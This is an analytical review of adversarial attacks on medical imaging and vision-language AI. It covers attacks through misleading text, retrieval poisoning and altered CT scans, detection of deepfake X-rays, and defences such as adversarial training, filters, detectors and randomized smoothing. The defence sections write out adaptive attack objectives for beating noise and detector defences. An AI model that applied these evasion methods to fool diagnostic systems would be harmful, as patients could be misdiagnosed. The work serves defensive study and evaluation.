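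Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, found this pattern in models that used images and text to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. To combine the two sources, they tried joining the features before classification, training a final layer to weigh two separate predictions, and adding the predictions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

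| Attack | Joined features | Trained weighting | Simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Image (PGD, small budget) | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Text (words replaced) | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Both | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

The same image attack reduced the image model alone to zero, so adding text with trained weighting gave almost complete protection. Combining the two models gave no protection when the text was attacked, as the combined model scored 33.0, slightly worse than the text model alone at 37.3.

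Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining sources makes models more robust. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the text included the radiologist's findings and impression, which often contained the diagnosis. A hospital diagnosing a new X-ray does not yet have that report. The attack on the text was also crude. It replaced words with supposed synonyms, producing sentences that a doctor would notice, such as "The lungs are authorize".

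Larger models also rely heavily on text, even without an attacker. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. Given the correct text, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% and 17%, respectively. When they swapped the X-ray and kept the text, both models still gave the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time.

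These are almost exactly the results we would expect if the models ignored the X-ray. Both models scored 83% from the text alone, so text with the opposite diagnosis should make them wrong about 83% of the time. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

Relying on the text was defensible in this test, since GPT-5 scored only 67% from the image alone. A careful radiologist would have pointed out that the text and the X-ray disagreed, but the models had to answer yes or no. Restrepo and colleagues therefore show which source the models follow when the two conflict, but not whether a model that could write freely would report the conflict.

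A system that looks up documents can also be attacked through its retrieval step. In *Medusa* (2025), altered images made such a system retrieve misleading medical evidence, and it then wrote reports of pneumonia or fluid in the lungs for patients whose scans showed neither. The retrieved documents did not correct the error because the altered image determined which ones the system retrieved.

### Have newer versions fixed the problem?

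The newest commercial models in these experiments, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and their suppliers have since released others. Results for the 2024 models that Clusmann and colleagues tested are weak evidence about the models a hospital would buy now.

The fairest way to judge progress is to run the same attack on an older and a newer model. In the surgical videos, false statements reduced accuracy to 26% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy also fell by fewer percentage points. The results for the cancer images are less clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer cancers under attack than Claude 3 Opus, but only because it missed fewer without the attack. The attack raised its miss rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 35 for the older model.

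Comparing models tested with different attacks can be misleading. Claude-3-haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four of five. But Lee and colleagues had refined the attack between the two tests, so the results do not show that the newer model is weaker.

### With a clinician checking the output

None of these attack studies measured whether a clinician who saw both the scan and the model's answer would catch the error. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts check critical decisions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a surgical team watching the video display is not a sufficient safeguard because false text can look like a routine equipment readout, but they did not test this on surgeons.

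*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the closest evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The suggestions were simple categories, and it is unknown whether a fluent written report would be more persuasive.

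Attacks would also be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of AI-written chest X-ray reports that involved no attack. Missed findings were recorded in 18.5% of evaluations of the AI-written reports, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' own reports. A radiologist who corrected a missed nodule in an AI draft would have little reason to suspect tampering.

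To measure how much protection a clinician provides, researchers would have to give radiologists a normal workload of scans with AI-drafted reports, alter some of the inputs, and count the errors that reach the signed reports.

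## Who would attack a diagnostic system, and would anyone notice?

Experiments can show that an attack works, but a hospital also needs to know whether anyone has a reason to try one. Finlayson and colleagues argue that insurance payments and drug approvals give people inside the health system a reason. Balendran and colleagues write that adversarial examples do not occur in real clinical settings because they usually come from the people who develop or test models.

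### Would fraud pay?

Finlayson and colleagues start from the money involved. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Insurers pay according to the recorded diagnosis and treatment, so some doctors and hospitals record whatever pays most. One Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

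Suppose an insurer tried to stop such fraud by having a model confirm from a photograph that a skin lesion needed surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could alter the photographs so that the model always agreed. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, a human reviewer would struggle to catch the fraud. Finlayson and colleagues describe similar temptations for a drug company whose trial depends on a model's measurements of tumours, and for an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model finds disease.

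Plenty of evidence shows that healthcare fraud is common. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research, cites US charges against 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. It gives the charges as an example of insurance fraud, not of an attack on AI.

The argument also depends on models controlling payments and approvals, which was still a forecast in 2018. Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require an algorithm's confirmation, but they labelled their scenarios hypothetical. If a doctor makes the decision after looking at the image, a fraudster may gain nothing by changing the model's answer.

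It is less clear why a fraudster would choose this method. Someone can bill for a treatment that never took place, or submit a picture of someone else's diseased skin, without knowing anything about machine learning. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could catch a borrowed image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, but a slightly altered image of the right patient would pass that check. This gives fraudsters a reason to use adversarial examples only if insurers make such comparisons.

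Motive and access also tend to belong to different people. According to Chang and colleagues, insurers may have the strongest financial incentive to manipulate a model but usually have little access to it. Patients might want a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list, but they rarely control the input unless they supply their own data, as in telemedicine. Clinicians may have a motive and control the images they submit, but they generally cannot see the model's parameters, so they would need black-box or no-box attacks, which are less reliable.

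The fraud argument is therefore strongest when a clinician sends images to an automated payment check that nobody reviews. It applies much less to a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan.

### Do adversarial examples stay in the laboratory?

Balendran and colleagues describe the research literature accurately, since researchers made the adversarial examples in published experiments. Other people may make them too, but a criminal who fooled an insurer's model would have no reason to publish the method.

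Their review could not have settled the matter because they collected research papers, not data on security incidents. They could count how often researchers studied attacks, but not how often hospitals suffered them. They make the remark while discussing which groups encounter which kinds of robustness problem, and they offer no separate evidence for it.

Finlayson and colleagues predict what people will do once payments depend on models, while Balendran and colleagues describe practice as they understood it in the early 2020s. Both could be right if few payment decisions yet depend on a model's analysis of an image.

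### What counts as an attack on a model?

Criminals regularly attack hospitals, but most of these attacks have nothing to do with a model's predictions. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. It may leave a diagnostic model unusable, but it doesn't make the model classify a tumour as healthy tissue. Data theft exposes patients' records without changing them. An intruder in the image archive could alter a scan, but the break-in alone doesn't show that they did. Chang and colleagues mention malware that prevented Illinois hospitals from submitting insurance claims, which did financial damage without making any diagnostic software give a wrong result.

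A documented attack on a deployed diagnostic model would need evidence that someone deliberately changed its inputs, training data or parameters to change its output. The fraud scenarios of Finlayson and colleagues and the poisoning scenarios of Abtahi and colleagues are hypothetical. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest case, a covert security test in which the researchers intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network. Their target was the scans rather than a model.

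How much reassurance a lack of reported attacks provides depends on how likely someone would be to detect and report one. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 20% chance that attacks are happening somewhere. If monitoring would reveal them 90% of the time, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If there were only a 5% chance that anyone would notice and report attacks, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate only to 19.2%. These percentages are invented, but the second case is probably closer to current practice. An attack can look like an ordinary mistake. A clinician committing fraud will not report it, and a hospital that keeps no trusted copy of the original image cannot check an altered one against it. The standard file format for medical images lets a scanner add a digital signature that would reveal later changes,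 but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital archive use it.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an attack has not happened if the victim would be sure to notice it. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a blackmailer who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. The victim would know at once, although it might not tell the public.

### Changing the scan instead of the model's answer

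Someone who can alter a stored scan may not need to fool a model. An ordinary evasion attack leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist who looks at the scan can overrule the model, as Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. If the attacker removes the tumour from the image, the scan shows healthy tissue and the radiologist will agree with the model.

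The model has then read the scan correctly, but the scan no longer shows the patient's body. Training the model to resist small pixel changes would not help, nor would a second opinion from another model or radiologist based on the same false scan. Agreement between the two readings might even make the doctor more confident.

Mirsky and colleagues tested this with software that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it by filling in part of the scan with new tissue. They gave three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, 80 complete scans to diagnose. Thirty had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed and 20 were untouched. The radiologists did not know that any scans had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy, though the paper's table of results implies 90% for removals (81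 of 90 readings). On the untouched scans, they were right in 59 of 60 readings.

Three-quarters of the scans were false, but when the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been. A hospital that relied on radiologists to report suspicious scans would have had almost no warning.

The researchers also tested a model that had won a million-dollar competition to detect lung cancer. They write that the altered scans fooled it every time, but their table shows that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans.

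The radiologists thought that all the added cancers needed follow-up, and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A new scan or a biopsy could reveal that the cancer was fake before treatment began, unless the attacker altered the new scan too. By then, an attacker who only wanted to frighten a political candidate into standing down might already have succeeded. Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous to the patient, because a doctor who sees a clear scan has less reason to order another.

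Fooling the model still makes sense when no person looks at the image, or when someone might inspect it later and it has to look genuine. Finlayson and colleagues' insurance scenarios meet both conditions.

### Can radiologists spot a fake?

Three later studies asked radiologists to tell real images from false ones. Zhou and colleagues used software to add signs of breast cancer to mammograms or remove them. Tordjman (2026) led a study of X-rays generated entirely by AI. ChatGPT produced images of various body parts, and RoentGen, a specialised program, produced chest X-rays. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer general-purpose image generators.

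| Study | Readers | Images | Without warning | When looking for fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | 3 | 80 CT scans without warning, 20 with | Misdiagnosed 99% of scans with added cancer and 94% with removed cancer | Misdiagnosed 60% and 87% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | 436 mammograms before training, 440 after | Not tested | Identified 29–71% of fakes before training and 27–70% after |
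| Tordjman | 17 | 154 X-rays in the ChatGPT set, 110 in the RoentGen set | 7 readers noticed that the ChatGPT set contained AI images | Classified 75% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 320 real and 1,280 synthetic X-rays | Not tested | Identified 45% of fakes |

The figures in the last two columns measure different things. Tordjman's 7 of 17 (41%) is a share of readers, not of fake images detected. The 75% is accuracy over equal numbers of real and synthetic images, where guessing would score 50%.

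Warning the radiologists in the CT study helped them more with added tumours than with removed ones. In 30 judgements about places where the software had removed cancer, they recognised only two removals, and they reported five that had never happened. The paper's results section gives misdiagnosis rates of 70% and 90% after the warning, but its introduction gives 60% and 87%. Counting the AI as a fourth reader that was wrong every time would account for the difference. All these percentages are imprecise because there were only five scans of each type.

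Training had mixed effects on the mammogram readers. Between the two tests, they studied 100 real images beside their altered versions. One reader went from identifying 35% of the fakes to 51%, and still recognised 97% of the real images. Another improved from 51% to 65% on fakes but fell from 65% to 49% on real images, which suggests that this reader became more inclined to call any image fake. The least experienced reader went from finding 44% of the fakes to 27%.

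The researchers' own model misclassified the same altered mammograms in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. The model was fairly weak and had found only 44 of 74 real cancers before the attack.

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports no correlation between radiologists' years of experience and their accuracy in detecting synthetic X-rays. Individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92% on the ChatGPT images. Tordjman said that fake images often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. Of four language models given the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored highest, at 85% and 83%. GPT-4o had generated the images, so these scores may not apply to fakes made with another company's software.

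Generated images based on a real person's X-ray are harder to detect. The radiologists identified 56.1% of the images that Wang and colleagues generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% when the generators were also given a normal X-ray from a patient of the same sex and similar age. Making the images required only an ordinary image generator and a description in plain language, not specialised medical software. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the images showed the disease accurately, so even those that looked real may not support a convincing diagnosis.

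The radiologists in that study also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. Fakes would be rare in a hospital, so these false alarms would far outnumber the correct warnings. If 10 of 10,000 X-rays were fakes of the harder kind, radiologists with the same error rates would flag about three of them and about 760 real X-rays. Fewer than one warning in 200 would be right, so few hospitals would investigate every warning.

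Radiologists find it easier to spot a fake X-ray when they can compare it with a real one. Wang and colleagues showed radiologists fakes they had previously missed, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% or 84.4% of the time, depending on which generator made it, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Hospitals seldom have a matching real image, although a patient's earlier scans might reveal a sudden change in anatomy.

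Radiologists may do even worse with MRI. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic images and 16.7% of real ones as synthetic, so they could barely tell the two apart. The test used individual images rather than full examinations, which might contain more clues.

None of these studies reproduced a normal hospital shift. Zhou and colleagues note that radiologists can usually consult a patient's history and earlier images, which would make a false scan easier to catch. But radiologists don't normally look for forgeries at work, so the results from those who weren't warned about them are more relevant.

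### Does cheaper hacking change the risk?

An outsider has to break into a hospital's systems before altering a scan, and AI is making that cheaper. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, on organisations in several sectors. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

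The NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are easy to spot for now because they generate so much activity, but later versions may be harder to detect. On 1 December the agency then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

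Easier break-ins mainly increase the threat to diagnostic systems from outsiders. More hospital archives are now within their reach, and image generators have reduced the skill needed to make a false X-ray. But a dermatologist who submits altered photographs to an insurer already has access and gains little from better hacking tools.

Easier access does not create a motive either. In its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Criminals who want money can already demand a ransom or sell stolen records without understanding a diagnostic model. Easier hacking will therefore probably bring hospitals more ransomware and data theft before it brings many altered scans. The risk of altered scans rises most for patients whom somebody has a particular reason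 to harm, such as the political candidate in Mirsky and colleagues' scenario.

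## Which defences hold up when tested?

Most published defences for diagnostic models address evasion attacks. Developers can train the model on altered images, clean or screen each image before the model processes it, choose a type of network that may be harder to fool, or add random noise in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness. These defences don't help against an attacker who removes the tumour from the scan itself.

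### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can pass a test because it makes the model more reliable, or only because it disrupts the attack the researchers chose. Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD are easy to disrupt. For example, if software rounds every pixel to one of eight shades before the model processes the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can look for them by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation. Researchers call this false protection gradient masking.

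In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If the defence adds random noise *η* to each image, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that works on average over many samples of noise, by maximising

E_*η*[*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ* + *η*), *y*)].

If a detector screens the images, the attacker tries to fool the model and the detector together, by maximising

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) − *λ* · *d*(*x* + *δ*),

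where *d* is the detector's suspicion score and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to escaping notice.

Attacks that ignore a defence are an easy test of it. The results apply only to attackers who don't know the defence is there, and a hospital can't count on attackers staying unaware for long, particularly if the vendor advertises it.

A defence that seems to work against one attack can fail against a slightly stronger standard one. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, studied models that look for malaria parasites in images of red blood cells. They stored the parameters of one model, Swin-Tiny, as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers so that it would fit on small devices, and expected the rounding to protect it from attack as well. The compressed model kept an accuracy of 68%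 under FGSM, a single-step attack, compared with 15% for the original. Its accuracy fell to zero under 20 steps of PGD with changes of at most 0.03 per pixel (about eight grey levels).

Hasan and colleagues attribute the apparent protection against FGSM to gradient masking. But their published procedure takes the gradients from the uncompressed model, where rounding could not have hidden them. The single-step attack images may instead have transferred poorly to the compressed model. Whatever the cause, a team that tested only with FGSM would have reported protection that did not exist.

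### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a budget:

min_*θ* E_(*x*,*y*)∼*D* [ max_‖*δ*‖≤*ε* *L*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ].

Here *θ* is the model's parameters and E is the average over the training data *D*. The inner part searches for the change *δ* that raises the loss most within the budget *ε*. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. The two alternate throughout training, so the model is always trained on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses.

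Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical in a deep network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. The resulting model has learned to resist the changes found by PGD, within one size limit and under one measure of distance, but a different kind of change may still cause it to make errors.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy, as the weighted-sum model from the earlier worked example shows. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 2/255 brighter in patients with the disease. Ordinary training gives it a small positive weight, and thousands of such small differences can add up to a good diagnosis. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 4/255 can more than reverse the difference. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, and the model loses information that would have helped with unaltered images.

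Whether the loss is noticeable depends on the data. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared several training methods on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. Their own method combines adversarial training with augmentation, which means adding artificially varied copies of the training images, in this case mainly with altered contrast. For each image it minimises

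*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*\*), *y*) + *λ* · JSD(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*_aug), *f*(*x* + *δ*\*)),

where *δ*\* is the change found by PGD and *x*_aug is the varied copy. The last term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for all three versions and grows as they differ.

On chest X-rays, none of the methods that used adversarial examples reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Plain adversarial training held up best under strong attacks, three to five percentage points ahead of the combined method. On ultrasound, both methods lost some accuracy on unaltered frames, so the two conflicting statements by Dong and colleagues about this loss could both be true, but of different datasets. Under the strongest attack on ultrasound, the combined method still classified more than 70% of frames correctly, while an earlier way of combining the two ideas fell to around 30%.

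The mammogram results are harder to interpret. Plain adversarial training was mostly no more than five points better than ordinary training, and the combined method was better than both until the attacks became very strong. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had some inherent robustness, since its accuracy stayed above 50% until the attack budget reached 5 on their scale. But the task had only two possible answers, so 50% accuracy may be no better than chance.

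They attacked every model with 20 steps of PGD, compared with seven during training. Adversarial training has no filter or detector to get round, so an attack that uses the trained model's own gradients already takes the defence into account. This makes the test fairer than most. However, the models had trained on the same type of attack, and the team lists other types as future work.

On X-rays, models with adversarial training alone resisted attack but gave clearly worse probabilities when the contrast changed. The combined method did better, but its training included images with altered contrast, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle changes it was not trained on.

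Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report a larger trade-off. On photographs of skin lesions, adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks by 58%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. Adding filters and image compression blocked 72% of altered images. They write that this combination preserved 89% of the original accuracy, "just a 3% drop", but those figures are consistent only if 89% is the accuracy itself. The paper also describes a poisoning attack in its methods and does not state how much the evasion attacks could alter the images, so these figures are weak evidence.

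Training time can grow by much more than 1.8 times. Each step of PGD needs a separate calculation through the whole network, so with seven steps, every round of training takes roughly eight times as much computation. Hasan and colleagues put the usual factor at five to ten. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

### Cleaning the image

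A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it may be able to filter images before they reach the model. A blur or a noise filter might remove the attacker's changes and leave the anatomy intact.

In November 2026, Dietrich and McShannon's *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* tested defences for a model that outlines thyroid nodules. They had videos of 192 nodules from 167 patients and kept 31 nodules for testing. The average Dice score, which measures overlap with a radiologist's outline, was 0.76 on unaltered images.

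Two attacks target ultrasound images. One adds grain near the edge of the nodule, imitating natural speckle. The other splits the image into wave patterns from coarse to fine and disturbs those in the middle range, which carry much of the tissue's texture. The attacker could submit 500 images to the model and see only the outlines it returned. With the same number of queries, a general-purpose attack that changes one pixel at a time lowered the Dice score by 0.01.

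The three defences needed no retraining. The first averages the model's output over five randomly resized and blurred copies. The second applies a fixed blur and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The third makes five copies with random shifts, noise and brightness changes, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Speckle attack | Texture attack |
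|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random resizing and blur | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Five copies with weighted voting | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The defences recovered 28% to 36% of the Dice score lost to the speckle attack, but none of their gains against the texture attack was statistically significant. With only 31 test images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting improvements as small as the ones it measured, so the texture result is inconclusive.

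Dietrich and McShannon call the loss of performance on unaltered images negligible because the Dice score fell by at most 0.003. Other measures did change with the fixed filter. The model found 81% of the nodule's area instead of 76%, but it also marked more healthy tissue by mistake. A measure of the largest errors along the outline rose from 33 to 41 pixels, on images 256 pixels wide. One unusual nodule accounts for much of the variation in that last measure, but a clinic that tracks a nodule's size would want to check it.

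The attacks were not adaptive. The researchers made the altered images once, using the undefended model, and then passed them through each defence. They consider this realistic because an attacker might not know that a hospital had added a filter. But their attacker works by sending images to the system and observing the outlines it returns. If the system includes a filter, those outlines already reflect it, so the search would adjust to the filter even if the attacker did not know about it. The test therefore represents only an attacker who prepared the images on an unprotected copy.

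The attacks may have been stronger than a real one, because the search used the radiologist's outline to measure progress, and an attacker may not have that outline. The speckle attack also changed some pixels by up to 69 grey levels, and nobody checked whether a clinician would notice.

### Detecting altered images

A detector tries to tell whether somebody has altered an image, without trying to repair it. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) use a program that adds random noise to the image and compares the model's output before and after. The two outputs should be nearly the same for a genuine image. For an altered one, the output should move back towards the original diagnosis, because noise disrupts the attacker's precise pattern more than it disrupts the anatomy. The program repeats this eight times,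 takes the median, and raises an alarm if the output moves further than it normally does for clean images.

One paper tested a method for detecting altered images on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, using three networks and four attacks. On average, the method caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones, or about 300 false alarms per 10,000 clean images. Detection rates ranged from 81.7% to 99.8% across the 36 combinations of image type, network and attack, and the paper's summary quotes the highest.

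These averages exclude images that the model had misread before any attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Missing a failed attack does little harm, but a hospital can't exclude the images its model misreads, because it doesn't know which they are. When the researchers included all 624 test X-rays for one network, the detection rate was 86.1%, compared with an average of 99.1% for the same network and dataset in the main test.

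Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska criticise a rival detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They write that nobody can craft such an attack against their own detector because it would have to survive random noise, but they did not try to craft one. Their own attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which leaves the altered image close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the diagnosis back. An attacker could keep going until the model gave the wrong diagnosis with high confidence, as the models attacked by Finlayson and colleagues did.

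Han and colleagues found that alterations to heart traces can also survive noise. In the weighted-sum model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 typically changes the score by less than a hundredth as much as the attack did, so it would reverse almost none of the attack's effect. Deep networks respond less evenly, which the detector exploits, but an attacker can look for changes that survive noise by averaging over it during the search.

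### Are transformers harder to fool?

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, 2022) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers on microscope slides of tumours. A convolutional network looks for small patterns by sliding the same filters across the whole image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. The two were equally accurate on unaltered slides, but the transformers were far more robust to white-box and black-box attacks. Adversarial training also helped the convolutional networks, provided the developers knew what type of attack to expect.

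If that advantage were general, a developer could gain robustness without losing accuracy by choosing a different network. The malaria experiments give only partial support. Hasan and colleagues compared a small convolutional network, MobileNetV3, with two transformers. Under white-box PGD with a limit of about eight grey levels, all three models scored zero. That result can't rank them, so the transformers may still have been harder to fool with smaller changes.

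Transferred attacks gave a different result. Images designed to fool MobileNetV3 left Swin-Tiny with an accuracy of 82%, or 81% after compression, even when each pixel could change by about 25 grey levels. Hasan and colleagues credit the transformer's design. But MobileNetV3 is convolutional, unlike Swin-Tiny, and they did not test images designed to fool a transformer, which an attacker could easily download.

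In 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues attacked pathology foundation models including UNI2-h and Virchow2, which are both vision transformers. The pattern designed on UNI2-h lowered accuracy by about 72 percentage points with Virchow2, but by about 46 with KimiaNet, a convolutional network tested on different images. Later work therefore supports a narrower claim than the one from 2022: attacks tend to transfer less well between different kinds of network. This helps a hospital only if the attacker designs the attack on a different kind of network from the one the hospital uses.

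Hasan and colleagues also found that Swin-Tiny did better than MobileNetV3 on blurred images, scoring 98.2% against 95.9% under the heaviest blur. Most of that gap was already present on unblurred images, where the two models scored 98.0% and 96.3%.

### A guarantee from random noise

Every defence described so far could fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get such a proof. Javed and colleagues trace it to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues.

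The method turns any classifier into a smoothed one. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the commonest answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the commonest answer, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 distance below

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

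can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

The formula comes from working out the worst case. Changing the image by a distance *r* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*. This does the most damage when a flat boundary separates the copies that get the most common answer from the rest, and the shift is straight towards that boundary. The probability of the most common answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/*σ*), and that of the runner-up rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/*σ*). These two values are equal when *r* equals *R*. No network can do worse, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

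With noise of 0.25, a commonest answer with a probability of at least 0.9 and a runner-up of at most 0.1, the radius is

*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

The guaranteed L2 distance of 0.32 is small when spread over a whole image. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image, scaled from 0 to 1, changes equally, the L2 distance is 224 times the change to each pixel. The guarantee therefore covers a change of about 0.0014 per pixel (0.32/224), roughly a third of one grey level in 255. Changing every pixel by a whole grey level gives a distance of 0.88, well outside the guarantee. PGD limited to one grey level per pixel reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' undefended retinal and chest X-ray models to zero.

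A larger radius requires more noise or higher confidence from the model. Noise of 0.25 already moves a typical pixel by tens of grey levels, which could hide a faint nodule. Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if the model's confidence doesn't fall, and it usually does. The added noise lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the model has to diagnose from noisy copies even when nobody has attacked. Training on noisy images can reduce this loss of accuracy, but it can't recover detail that the noise has hidden.

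Certifying a larger radius takes more computation, because the program estimates *p*_A by counting. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that *p*_A is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to about 0.375. If 100,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to 0.95, which is still only about one grey level per pixel.

These repeated runs explain a contradiction in the survey by Javed and colleagues. Their table of defences gives smoothing a "low computational cost", but they later warn that the computation required can be prohibitive. Preparing a model for smoothing takes little computation, since it needs at most some extra training with noise and no search for attacks. But each diagnosis then requires one run per noisy copy. Hasan and colleagues calculate that 100 copies would raise the time for one image from 0.1 to about 10 seconds on the ordinary processor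 they used for Swin-Tiny.

Ten seconds hardly matters for a chest X-ray whose AI result already takes five minutes to arrive. But each image in the malaria task shows a single cell, so checking 200 cells would take about 34 minutes instead of 21 seconds, which is too slow for a quick test in a rural clinic. At 100,000 copies, even a single image would take nearly three hours.

Smoothing guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a model calls a collapsed lung normal in 95% of the noisy copies, smoothing certifies the wrong answer. The guarantee also does not cover changes outside the radius, such as an X-ray redrawn by a diffusion model or a line of text added to the image.

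### When is a defence worth its cost?

Attacks are probably rare, while a loss of ordinary accuracy affects patients every day. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented figures, in which a defence lowers a malaria model's accuracy on normal images from 98% to 92%. Suppose the defended model is also right on 50% of attacked images, and the undefended one on none. If a share *q* of all images has been attacked, the defence improves overall accuracy only when

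0.92(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* > 0.98(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above 10.7%. More than one image in ten would have to be an attack. If the defence cost only 0.3 percentage points, about one in 170 would be enough. A cheap filter that stops some attacks may therefore be a better choice than a strong defence that makes the model worse.

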